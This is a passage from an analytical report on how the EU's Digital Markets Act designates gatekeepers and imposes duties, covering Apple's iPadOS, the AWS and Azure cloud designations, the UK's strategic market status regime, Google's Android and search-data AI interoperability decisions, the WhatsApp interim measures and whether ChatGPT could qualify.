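In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that the App Store, its iPhone operating system iOS, its browser Safari and its messaging service iMessage met the thresholds. It said that iPadOS did not. The Commission agreed that iPadOS was a separate service from iOS. On 5 September it designated Apple for the App Store, iOS and Safari, and opened an investigation into iPadOS. The opening decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), sets out why the Commission thought Apple might qualify for iPadOS anyway.

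Apple's market value was above €75 billion. In 2021 iPadOS had more than enough business users, but fewer than 45 million monthly end users. The Commission then went through the structural elements:

- **Network effects.** People can open their passwords, photos and messages on any Apple device, start an email on one and finish it on another, and send files wirelessly to friends nearby.
- **Scale and scope.** The cost of developing iPadOS depends little on how many people use it, and Apple can spread that cost over a large number of devices and services.
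- **Lock-in.** Someone who replaces an iPad with another company's tablet loses these conveniences and faces high switching costs.
- **Vertical integration.** Apple makes the tablet, its operating system and the store that supplies its apps, and could use profits from one product to support another.

Some of this evidence is only loosely about network effects. Opening the same photos on an iPhone and an iPad is useful however many other people own iPads, so it is more a benefit of owning several Apple products than a network effect. Sending files to friends is a better example because it depends on which devices they own. The observations about lock-in are stronger and would probably have been enough to justify an investigation.

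The Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. According to ICTbusiness' *EC Designates Apple iPadOS as the Gatekeeper Under the DMA*, it found that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, while its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that Apple's other products discouraged tablet owners from switching, and that businesses could not easily give up such a large and lucrative group of customers, especially for certain kinds of app, such as games.

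The European Commission's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act* notes that this was the first investigation of its kind. It took just under eight months. The case was fairly easy. iPadOS had missed one threshold by a modest margin, partly because the Commission counted tablets and phones separately. If the Commission had treated iOS and iPadOS as one operating system, as it treated the App Store as one store across Apple's devices, the presumption would have covered both. The Commission used its judgement to correct a gap that came from how it had separated the two services.

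### Why cloud services could not reach the user figures

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage or software that runs in a provider's data centres. The DMA has listed it as a core platform service from the start, but in 2023 none of the major providers notified the Commission of a cloud service. They said they did not meet the thresholds.

The reason is largely how the DMA's annex counts end users. Suppose ten million people use a bank's mobile app that runs on AWS. They are the bank's customers and do not deal with Amazon, so on a natural reading of the annex they are not end users of AWS. The bank, which pays Amazon for the service, counts once. Under this count, a provider would need 45 million business customers to reach the threshold, but the EU has a little over 30 million businesses.

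The count of business users is also narrow, because it includes only businesses that provide their own cloud services on the provider's infrastructure, for example by selling accounting software over the internet. During the consultation for the DMA's 2026 review, respondents told the European Commission that these definitions made the thresholds hard for a cloud service to meet, and several asked the Commission to use its judgement instead.

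The threshold was a sensible measure for iPadOS, though it produced a slightly wrong result. It was the wrong measure for cloud services because even the largest provider cannot reach it, so it cannot be used to distinguish powerful providers from weak ones. Lowering it by a few million would not have solved the problem.

### What the Commission relied on for AWS and Azure

The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced three investigations, opened on 18 November 2025. Two examined whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for AWS and Azure. The third concerns whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing, and its report is due within 18 months. The Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's investigating team for all three.

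The European Commission issued its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026 in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It accepted that neither company's cloud service met the thresholds and relied on other facts for each requirement.

For significant impact, it pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services. For the gateway requirement, it relied on AWS and Azure being the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, with high turnover and very large numbers of established users. The two services' capacity and investment had grown well beyond their competitors', and their customers faced lock-in and high switching costs. For durability, it relied on the two having led the market for many years.

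The final decisions of 8 December confirmed these findings. The European Commission described AWS and Azure as gateways for businesses that need to run digital services for consumers, in industries such as travel, healthcare, finance and retail. It said switching was difficult mainly because of proprietary technical features. For instance, a company that has built its software around one provider's own database system may have to rewrite much of that software before moving. The Commission also said that both services had led the market for nearly two decades, although Microsoft only opened Azure to paying customers in 2010.

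Market shares give a rough idea of the scale. IO+'s *EU forces AWS and Azure to end vendor lock-in* (2026) puts AWS at 28 per cent of the global cloud market and Azure at 21 per cent, with estimates of their combined share in Europe ranging from 55 to 70 per cent. Such estimates depend on which services are included. The Commission did not have to decide which to count, because a designation does not require it to define a market.

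### How AI entered the reasoning

The European Commission cited AI in its case for designation. In June it wrote that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", so customers were choosing a cloud provider partly for the AI that came with it. It also found that AI was greatly increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep a large part of this new demand within their own ecosystems. By December it had shifted its emphasis to investment, saying that large-scale spending on AI services reinforced the dependence it had already found.

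IO+ describes how customers may become tied to a cloud provider. A company might rent AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service and build its products around them. Its data and software then sit in Amazon's cloud, and each AI feature it adds makes leaving harder. Partnerships can add to this effect. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and both AI developers run models in their investors' data centres.

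AI was therefore additional evidence of lock-in and scale. The Commission could probably have reached the same result without it, because the two services had led the market for so long. The decisions designate Amazon and Microsoft for their cloud services. They do not make OpenAI or Anthropic a gatekeeper, and they contain no finding about what any AI model can do.

The Commission's finding of dependence still comes closer to risk-relevant power than a count of users does. A hospital that cannot leave its cloud provider for many months also cannot quickly escape a provider that fails or acts against it. But the Commission asked whether customers could move to a competitor at a reasonable cost, which is a question about competition. A hospital might be able to change providers within a year, which would be enough for a competitive market, and still be helpless during a week-long outage. A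 test for severe risk would have to consider such short outages.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's objections

Amazon argues that the DMA does not fit cloud services because they are not platforms that connect different groups of users. An app store connects developers with phone owners, whereas AWS rents computers to businesses that find their own customers. IO+ reports that analysts make a similar point, describing cloud infrastructure as a vertical pipeline and the DMA as a law for two-sided platforms.

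Comparing the cloud decisions with the services that escaped designation gives this objection some force. Gmail did not count as an important gateway, because a shop can email Gmail users from any provider. The same reasoning applies to cloud services, since a shop whose website runs on a small European cloud service can reach the same consumers as one that uses AWS. Amazon does not control access to those consumers the way Apple controls access to iPhone owners.

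The Commission's best reply is that once the shop has chosen AWS and its software depends on it, the shop reaches its customers through AWS and cannot easily reach them any other way. The text of the DMA also supports the Commission. It lists cloud computing as a core platform service, and that entry would be almost meaningless if a gateway had to match two groups of users, because hardly any cloud service could qualify. On balance, the Commission seems to have the stronger argument, but it depends heavily on the evidence of switching costs, which Amazon will presumably contest.

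According to The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026), Amazon's second, more political objection is that applying the DMA to cloud services would regulate away Europe's competitiveness and resilience. Even if this were true, it would be a reason to change the law, not to read Article 3(8) differently.

Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Microsoft accuses the Commission of ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. The Commission groups Google with Amazon and Microsoft as the three "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud infrastructure, on which many independent AI developers depend. If Google Cloud also meets the requirements, the obvious remedy is to designate it rather than release Azure. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the Commission selects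 its cases. The Commission did not have to investigate every large provider at once, and a company it investigates has to follow rules that a growing competitor does not.

Amazon has said it will challenge its designation in court. IO+ reports that Microsoft plans to do the same, but Foo mentions such a plan only for Amazon.

### Companies whose durable position is still to come

A company can also qualify before its position is entrenched, if the Commission can foresee that it will soon become entrenched. The company must already meet the other two requirements, having a significant impact and serving as an important gateway, so the provision does not cover a start-up that might one day become important.

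Article 17(4) of the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission impose on such an emerging gatekeeper only those duties, from a list of nine, that are needed to stop it from entrenching itself "by unfair means". The list includes letting businesses offer different prices elsewhere, letting outside developers connect their products to the service, letting users take their data with them and making it easy to cancel. It leaves out some heavier duties, such as the ban on ranking one's own products above those of competitors.

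The invented video platform from the previous section shows how much time this could save. After its second year it had 48 million end users and 9,000 business users, and it was growing fast. If the Commission had opened an investigation at the start of Year 3 and met its twelve-month target, the reduced duties could have applied from the middle of Year 4. Under the presumption, the first duties came in November of Year 6. But in Year 2 the company met neither financial threshold, with a market value of €45 billion and EU turnover of €1.1 billion, so the Commission would have had to prove a significant impact by other means and predict that the growth would last.

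In April 2026 the European Commission said it had not yet used this option but was keeping it in mind as it monitored candidates for designation. The Commission did not use it in the December cloud decisions either, because it found that AWS and Azure were already entrenched. The provision may have gone unused because it applies only during a short period. Early on, there is little evidence that a position will last. By the time the evidence is good, the company may have met the user figures for three years or be close to doing so, and the Commission can avoid the extra work by waiting.

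### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom relies on judgement for every designation. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" for a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. Strategic significance can come from the company's size, the number of other businesses that rely on it, its ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how other businesses behave. The company's turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, but meeting this minimum does not create a presumption that the company should be designated.

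To decide whether market power is entrenched, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what developments it would expect if it did not designate the company.

| | DMA thresholds | DMA judgement | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Ten listed kinds | Ten listed kinds | Any digital activity linked to the UK |
| Numerical minimum | All the thresholds | None | Turnover only |
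| Who has to make the case | The company, to escape | The Commission | The CMA |
| View of the future | None | Foreseeable developments | At least five years |
| Time for the decision | 45 working days | 12 months, as a target | 9 months, which the CMA can extend |

Under the DMA, a company that is not yet entrenched can be designated on a forecast that it will be, but a company that is entrenched today qualifies without one. The UK's CMA needs a forecast in every case, so a company that is dominant today can avoid designation if new technology is likely to erode its position.

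The CMA opened an investigation into Google's search services in January 2025 and gave the company strategic market status in general search on 10 October. Google handled more than 90 per cent of general searches in the UK, but people were beginning to ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT instead. The CMA recognised that these assistants might become serious competitors, but did not expect them to end Google's market power within five years.

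Forecasts of this kind deserve modest confidence. In October 2020, five years before the decision, ChatGPT did not exist, and an official forecasting the next five years would have had little reason to expect it. The CMA can revisit its decision, and a designation expires after five years unless the CMA renews it, which limits the damage from a wrong forecast.

The CMA also had to decide which of Google's AI products belonged to search. It included AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through a conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant, Google's separate chatbot, but promised to keep that decision under review as the market developed. In January 2026 it proposed duties for Google, including letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and ranking results fairly in both AI features. Those proposals did not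 extend the designation to the Gemini assistant.

The designation covers particular products rather than the technology behind them. Google uses its Gemini models in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the assistant, so much the same AI is covered when someone reaches it through the search page but not when they open the assistant. This is reasonable for a competition authority, since Google's market power was in search. It would be an odd boundary for a test of what an AI system might do, because a dangerous flaw in a model could appear in every product that uses it. The EU treats AI Overviews in a similar way. The European Commission holds Alphabet responsible for making sure that they comply with the DMA as part of Google Search, which is a designated service.

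### False negatives, time and the risk in court

The European Commission defends qualitative designation as a way to catch gatekeepers that the numerical thresholds miss, and it has a good case on cloud services. Without it, the two largest cloud providers in the EU would have stayed outside the DMA indefinitely because the method of counting did not fit their services.

So far, however, the Commission has used its judgement only to add services to existing gatekeepers, never to designate a new company. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were all gatekeepers already, and in the cloud cases the Commission relied on that status to establish their significant impact. It is untested whether judgement would work as well against an independent company, such as an AI developer with no other designated service. The Commission would have to prove that company's significant impact from scratch.

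Designation by judgement is also less predictable for companies. A company can compare its own figures with the thresholds and know roughly where it stands. In 2023 Amazon could correctly tell the Commission that AWS did not meet them, yet three years later AWS was designated under the same definitions. The Next Web describes the Commission as "stepping around the very thresholds" of the regime. That is a little unfair, since Article 3(8) was in the law from the beginning. But Amazon could not have worked out from it when the Commission would act, or why it would investigate AWS and Azure before Google Cloud.

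A decision based on judgement also gives a company more to challenge in court. Without the presumption, the Commission has to defend every step, including how hard it is to switch and how long the company's position will last. The General Court annulled Marketplace's designation and objected to vague and hypothetical reasoning about whether the service still had business users. A finding about a company's foreseeable position would be even more open to that criticism.

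Apple used its case against its designation to attack the DMA's requirement that it let other companies' products work with its own. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple's Appeal on its Designation Decision*, the court found that this duty had no direct legal connection with the designation decision. That helps the Commission, because if Amazon sues over AWS, it will probably have to focus on whether AWS is a gateway and leave complaints about the burden of particular duties for another case.

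Designation by judgement also takes time, although the Commission says its monitoring allows it to recognise and designate new gatekeepers swiftly. In the cloud cases, it sent its preliminary findings about five weeks after the six-month target and decided almost three weeks after the twelve-month one. These delays were small, but the Commission had waited more than two years after its first designations before it opened the investigations. AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply, over four years after the DMA took effect.

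Amazon and Microsoft had led the cloud market for so long that another year probably made little difference to their position. Delay matters more for an AI service that has gone from launch to hundreds of millions of users in two years. A twelve-month investigation followed by six months to comply would take almost as long as the service had existed, and its business customers would keep building their products around it in the meantime.

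## The duties that follow without proof of abuse

The duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the DMA apply to a service six months after the Commission lists it. For the first gatekeepers, they began on 7 March 2024. The Commission does not have to show dominance, abuse or harm first. To fine a gatekeeper, it has to prove that the company broke one of the duties, but not that the breach damaged competition. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes the Commission's 2025 decision about Apple, which said the legislator had "explicitly rejected" case-by-case investigation of such effects.

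The DMA has no general efficiency defence, so a gatekeeper cannot escape a duty by arguing that its conduct improved the product. The Commission can suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances outside the company's control mean that complying would endanger the viability of its EU business. It can also grant an exemption on grounds of public health or public security. A few duties have their own narrow exceptions. For example, a company that has to open its operating system to outside products may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity.

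### What gatekeepers have to do

The European Parliament and Council wrote more than twenty duties into the three articles. Most of them serve one of six purposes:

| Purpose | What the gatekeeper must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the combination of data | Get a person's consent before combining their data across services | Microsoft offers a less personalised LinkedIn to people who refuse |
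| Letting data move | Give users and businesses free, continuous access to their own data | A seller can retrieve its Amazon sales records and show them to a lender |
| Interoperability | Let outside products work with the service as well as the gatekeeper's own do | Meta must let other messaging services exchange texts with WhatsApp if they ask |
| Equal ranking | Rank its own products by the same rules as everyone else's | Google may not favour its own hotel results over similar ones |
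| No tying | Not make people take one service in order to get another | Apple may not force app developers to use its payment system |
| Free choice | Let users change default settings and let businesses promote offers elsewhere | iPhone owners choose a browser from a list that includes Safari's rivals |

Some duties take effect in stages. A messaging gatekeeper must first support texts and files between two people, then group chats two years after designation, and voice and video calls after four. Gatekeepers also may not use misleading screens to get around a duty, or make a service worse for people who use their rights.

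### Fines and specification decisions

A fine for breaking a duty can reach 10 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Next Web's *The EU has told Google what it must do* estimates that the maximum could exceed $35 billion for Alphabet. The Commission has stayed far below the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for its "consent or pay" model. Meta had told Facebook and Instagram users to let it combine their data or pay for a subscription, and the Commission found that this did not give them the specific choice that the DMA requires.

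The European Commission also fined Google on 23 July 2026, as its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced. Of the €890 million, €460 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, and €430 million was for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside Google Play. The total is about 3 per cent of the maximum fine that The Next Web estimated.

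The finding about search results closely resembles the Google Shopping case. The Commission opened this investigation within three weeks of the duty taking effect and decided 28 months later, compared with nine years in the earlier case. But 28 months is still a long time for a law meant to speed up enforcement, and Google can appeal.

A gatekeeper's non-compliance counts as systematic under the DMA if the Commission issues three non-compliance decisions against it within eight years. If the company has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose structural remedies or temporarily ban it from buying other digital companies. Google received two non-compliance decisions on the same day, so a third within eight years would make its non-compliance systematic.

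Under Article 8, the Commission can also specify what a company must do to comply with a duty in Article 6 or 7, without accusing it of a breach. The Commission must send its preliminary findings within three months, invite comments from third parties and decide within six months. The decision is binding but carries no fine, though a company that ignores it risks a non-compliance case.

### What the duties have changed so far

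According to the European Commission's 2026 review, more than 45 per cent of users of some gatekeepers' services refuse to let the company combine their data, and on some consent screens the share reaches 90 per cent. This is good evidence that many people want the choice, but weaker evidence about competition, because someone who refuses usually carries on using the same service. The Commission does not name the gatekeepers, and it acknowledges that the design of a consent screen can strongly affect what people choose. Since January 2026 Meta has also offered a free version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising, but the Commission did not yet have figures on how many people choose it.

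Far fewer people use the right to move their data. The Commission counts thousands of users and about 40 outside companies that have connected to the gatekeepers' export tools. Almost every listed service has more than 45 million users in the EU, so these users are a tiny share.

The figures for browsers look better. After Apple introduced its choice screen, the small browser Aloha reported 250 per cent more new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. But these are the companies' own figures, and large percentage gains can still leave a small browser with few users. They also don't show how many users the browsers would have gained without the choice screen. The Commission also says that gatekeepers have dropped or avoided some practices because of its scrutiny. This effect may be important, but it is very hard for outsiders to check.

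The duty to share search data had almost no effect for more than two years. Google must give other search engines access to anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google's original offer removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. The offer had no meaningful uptake. A duty that applies without proof of abuse can still achieve little if the gatekeeper decides how to carry it out.

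### Opening Google Search and Android to other companies' AI

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened two specification proceedings about Google, one on search data and one on Android. It adopted both decisions on 16 July, just within the six-month limit, and published them in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Under the search decision, AI chatbots are eligible for the data if they offer search functions. Many chatbots look up recent web pages before they answer, so better search can make their answers more accurate. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also either have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, at a price based mainly on the cost of sharing it.

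Before sharing search data, Google must remove names, internet addresses and exact times so that nobody can easily link one person's searches together. It must also drop queries that contain rare terms, such as street addresses or passwords. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, type of device and language.

Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

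The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) predicted that sharing the data would help competitors overcome Google's advantages of scale and network effects. This is plausible, since Google has had more than 90 per cent of the market for decades and learns from all those searches. But nobody has used the data yet, and the privacy rules will remove many of the unusual queries that small search engines find hardest to answer.

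The Android decision concerns AI assistants on phones. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use functions of Android that are almost entirely closed to assistants that people install themselves. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge. They let an assistant:

- start when someone says its name or holds down the home button
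- read data from apps, the screen and the phone's sensors
- carry out tasks inside other apps, such as sending an email or ordering food
- run in the background and use AI models stored on the phone

Screen automation lets an assistant open apps in a hidden window and operate them as a person would while the owner does something else. Users must consent before an assistant can access any of the features. Google must open most of the features by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

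For five of the most powerful features, including screen automation, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate first. As Wolters Kluwer points out, this puts Google in charge of approving its own competitors, directly or through certifiers it accepts. One condition is that the assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" (the dangers of software that acts by itself), which no simple test can establish. In its earlier Apple decision, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from interoperability. The more likely explanation for the change, according to Wolters Kluwer, is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case.

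Google took the Commission to court on 29 September 2026. It argues that Android is already open to other services and that the search-data rules lack adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order in the meantime.

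### The WhatsApp case under the older law

The Commission took a different route with WhatsApp, opening an abuse of dominance investigation into Meta in December 2025. On 15 October, Meta had banned other companies' AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp, which left only its own assistant, Meta AI. In March 2026 Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

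This was an interim measure, a temporary order while the main investigation continues. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission could impose it only after finding that, at first sight, Meta was dominant in consumer messaging apps and was abusing that position by closing infrastructure it had previously opened to others. It also had to find an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that its fees restored real access.

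Although WhatsApp was already on the DMA list, the Commission used an older law, Article 102, probably because no DMA duty clearly fits. Article 7 requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service. The duty to give businesses fair conditions of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not messaging. The Commission could extend it to messaging only after a further market investigation. Article 102 isn't tied to a fixed list, so it can cover conduct that the legislators did not foresee.

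| | WhatsApp under Article 102 | Android under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission had to establish | Dominance and abuse at first sight, and an urgent risk of irreparable harm | Which measures would give outside assistants effective access |
| Start | Meta's ban, October 2025 | Duty in force, March 2024 |
| Proceedings opened | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Order | June 2026 | July 2026 |
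| Deadline for access | Five working days | August 2027 for most features |
| Duration | Until a final decision, or June 2029 at the latest | No fixed end |

The abuse case against Meta led to an order within eight months of the ban, although proving abuse is supposed to be the slower route. Android users will have waited more than three years from the start of Google's duty. Part of the difference is technical, since Meta only had to reopen an interface that had worked until October, while Google has to build new functions into its operating system. Meta's earlier openness also helped the Commission argue that there was an abuse. This would probably have been harder to argue about Android functions that Google had always kept for its own assistant.

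Interim measures are also rare, and this was the first such order since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal, calling the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The competition commissioner, Ribera (2026), hopes to decide the main case within three years, but the courts could then take several more. For example, the Court of Justice upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over Google's Android licences on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision (PPC Land).

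### Would these duties make AI power less dangerous?

The duties exist to open markets, so any effect on severe risk is a side effect. They can reduce risk-relevant power mainly by making a harmful or failing system easier to replace. Suppose a delivery company lets Gemini manage its drivers' messages, calendars and orders on their Android phones. If Gemini starts making dangerous mistakes, installing another assistant won't solve the problem, because the others cannot do the same work inside those apps. Once other assistants have equal access, the company could switch within a day. The duties on moving data and changing providers also make systems easier to replace, although moving a hospital's cloud systems takes much longer than changing an app.

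An alternative is less useful if it has the same weakness as the service it would replace. Two assistants from different companies may run on the same AI model or in the same data centre, and Articles 5 to 7 do not require them to be independent. People also have to keep an alternative ready, and the low use of the data-export tools suggests that most do not.

Limits on combining data may reduce power slightly. A company that can link someone's searches, messages and purchases can influence that person more effectively, and so could an AI system with access to the same records. But each user can waive the limit by consenting, so if 45 per cent of a service's 100 million users refuse, the company can still combine the data of the other 55 million.

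The duties on ranking, tying and steering customers would leave most of the power that matters for AI risk unchanged. When Google complies with the July decisions, some revenue from hotel bookings and app sales may go to other businesses. But Google will own as much computing power as before, its models will be as capable, and its engineers will find them no easier to shut down. The duties also do not cover a dangerous model that is still in a laboratory and is not used in a listed service.

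The Android decision is the most likely to spread capable AI. Around 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, and many companies' assistants will be able to read their screens and operate their apps. Each assistant adds another company whose mistakes or security failures could expose people's emails and payments. Google has warned that such deep access bypasses safety guardrails and risks a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The concern is reasonable, although Google has an obvious commercial interest in raising it.

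The decisions mostly spread access, though, rather than the ability to build powerful AI. Google must let other services use the small models already stored on Android phones, but it need not share its largest models or its search algorithms. The ban on training general-purpose models with search data closes off another way to build such AI, if auditors can enforce it. That may be difficult because it is hard to tell from a finished model which data its developer used.

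Whether wider access improves safety depends on which danger is more likely. If the main danger is that people cannot do without one assistant, several assistants with equal access are safer than one. If any sufficiently capable system might do severe harm, each additional system with deep access adds risk. For today's phone assistants, the benefit of having alternatives probably outweighs the added risk, because the assistants are already on the market and most of the added harm would be fraud or data theft affecting individual users. This argument would be much weaker for an AI system that could disable a power grid.

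Equal access can also conflict with caution. As worded, Article 6(7) would let Google withdraw screen automation from everyone, including Gemini, if it thought the feature too dangerous. But Google could not reserve the feature for Gemini just because it trusts its own engineers more. A safety regulator might want to treat developers differently if good evidence showed that one was more careful than another.

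The certificates for the five most powerful features allow some of this. Wolters Kluwer's objection to them is persuasive on competition grounds, because Google could use vague conditions to delay its rivals. For safety, however, somebody should judge whether an assistant can resist manipulation before it operates people's apps, even if that is difficult. Google has too much control over that judgement. It may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. If Gemini causes the same harm, Google would be judging its own product.

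## Whether ChatGPT and other AI assistants would qualify

ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. That is about four times the DMA's end-user threshold, but ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, is not a gatekeeper for any service. ChatGPT search has not yet been above the threshold for three years. It is also unclear which kind of core platform service ChatGPT is, because the DMA's list does not include generative AI.

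### Search engine or virtual assistant

An AI assistant could fit two of the ten listed categories. One is the virtual assistant, which Article 2(12) of the DMA defines as software that "can process demands, tasks or questions", whether people speak, type or gesture, and that "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot meets the first part of this definition by answering questions, and meets the second if it can, for example, order a taxi through another company's app. ChatGPT has moved closer to this category as OpenAI has let outside developers connect their apps to it.

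The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 regulation. The definition covers a digital service that lets people enter queries in any form to search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and that returns results in any format. In its July 2026 decision on Google's search data, the Commission had to determine whether chatbots fit this definition, because only search engines can receive the data.

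PPC Land, citing the text of the decision, reports that Alphabet argued that chatbots do not fit the DMA's definition of an online search engine and are virtual assistants instead. Alphabet said that people use chatbots for other purposes, and that chatbots cannot handle "navigational" queries, where someone types the name of a website to reach it. The Commission replied that chatbots do give links, at least when people ask for them, and that "any subject" in the definition refers to the topic of a query, not the user's reason for making it.

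The Commission also relied on how these products work. A language model writes the text, while a separate search component finds current information on the web. Like a traditional search engine, this component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages. The Commission concluded that the search component counts as a search engine even when a company offers it as part of a broader service.

Alphabet had an obvious reason to keep competing chatbots out of the category, but its argument could have created an obligation for Alphabet later. If chatbots are virtual assistants, so is its own Gemini, and Alphabet would have to notify the Commission once Gemini met the user thresholds for three years.

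The decision committed the Commission to a reading of the DMA under which ChatGPT's search function is a listed service, though it did not designate any chatbot. ChatGPT could also be a virtual assistant, just as Facebook and Messenger count as separate services although Meta offers them together.

Assistants that belong to existing gatekeepers can come under the DMA more easily. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes a 2024 policy brief in which the Commission described two routes. A generative AI company may itself offer a core platform service and meet the requirements, or a gatekeeper may build generative AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, in which case the duties also cover the AI feature. The July decision applies the second route to Google by requiring Alphabet to include data from AI Mode, its conversational search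 feature, in the data it shares. The Commission also found that Gemini is a way into Google Search, but postponed deciding how Google should share Gemini's data. OpenAI has no designated service, so ChatGPT could come under the DMA only by the first route.

The EU could also extend the list. Under Article 19, the Commission can investigate whether to add a new kind of service and aims to report within 18 months. Only the Parliament and the Council can then add it, by amending the DMA. The DMA itself took almost two years from proposal to entry into force. If an investigation began early in 2027 and lasted 18 months, and the amendment took as long as the DMA did, generative AI would join the list around the middle of 2030.

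### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks that large online services create for society. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the EU's strictest online safety rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

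The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it converses with people and searches the web. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and the service's risks to minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
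|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Less illegal content and fewer risks to society | Fair and contestable markets |
| User threshold | 45 million monthly users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users |
| Period | Six-month average | Three financial years |
| Financial threshold | None | €7.5 billion EU turnover or €75 billion market value |
| Main duties | Risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers | Data, interoperability, ranking, tying, free choice |
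| Time to comply | Four months | Six months |

DSA designation also depends on a structural threshold, but a much simpler one than the DMA's. OpenAI first reported more than 45 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission designated the service eleven months after that period ended. Part of the delay probably came from the novelty of treating a chatbot as a search engine, since its size was clear from the figures.

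Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the decision does not appear to separate the two, and sees a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. It compares ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging.

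The same question would come up under the DMA. Many conversations with ChatGPT never involve a web search. If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search engine, someone who asked for recent news would be using a designated service, but perhaps would not be when they asked for help with a letter in the next message.

It is doubtful whether the Commission has said that it is considering a DMA designation. On 30 July 2026, *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had called a "gatekeeper" designation possible for both services, and linked the remark to the DMA. The spokesperson was probably talking about the DSA, because the remark referred to user numbers that the two companies had announced themselves, and DSA designations are based on these numbers. On the same day, *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan,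 2026) reported that the Commission planned to designate both services under the DSA, which it did a month later.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine. They add that the DMA's test is more demanding than the one ChatGPT has just met.

### ChatGPT's figures against the thresholds

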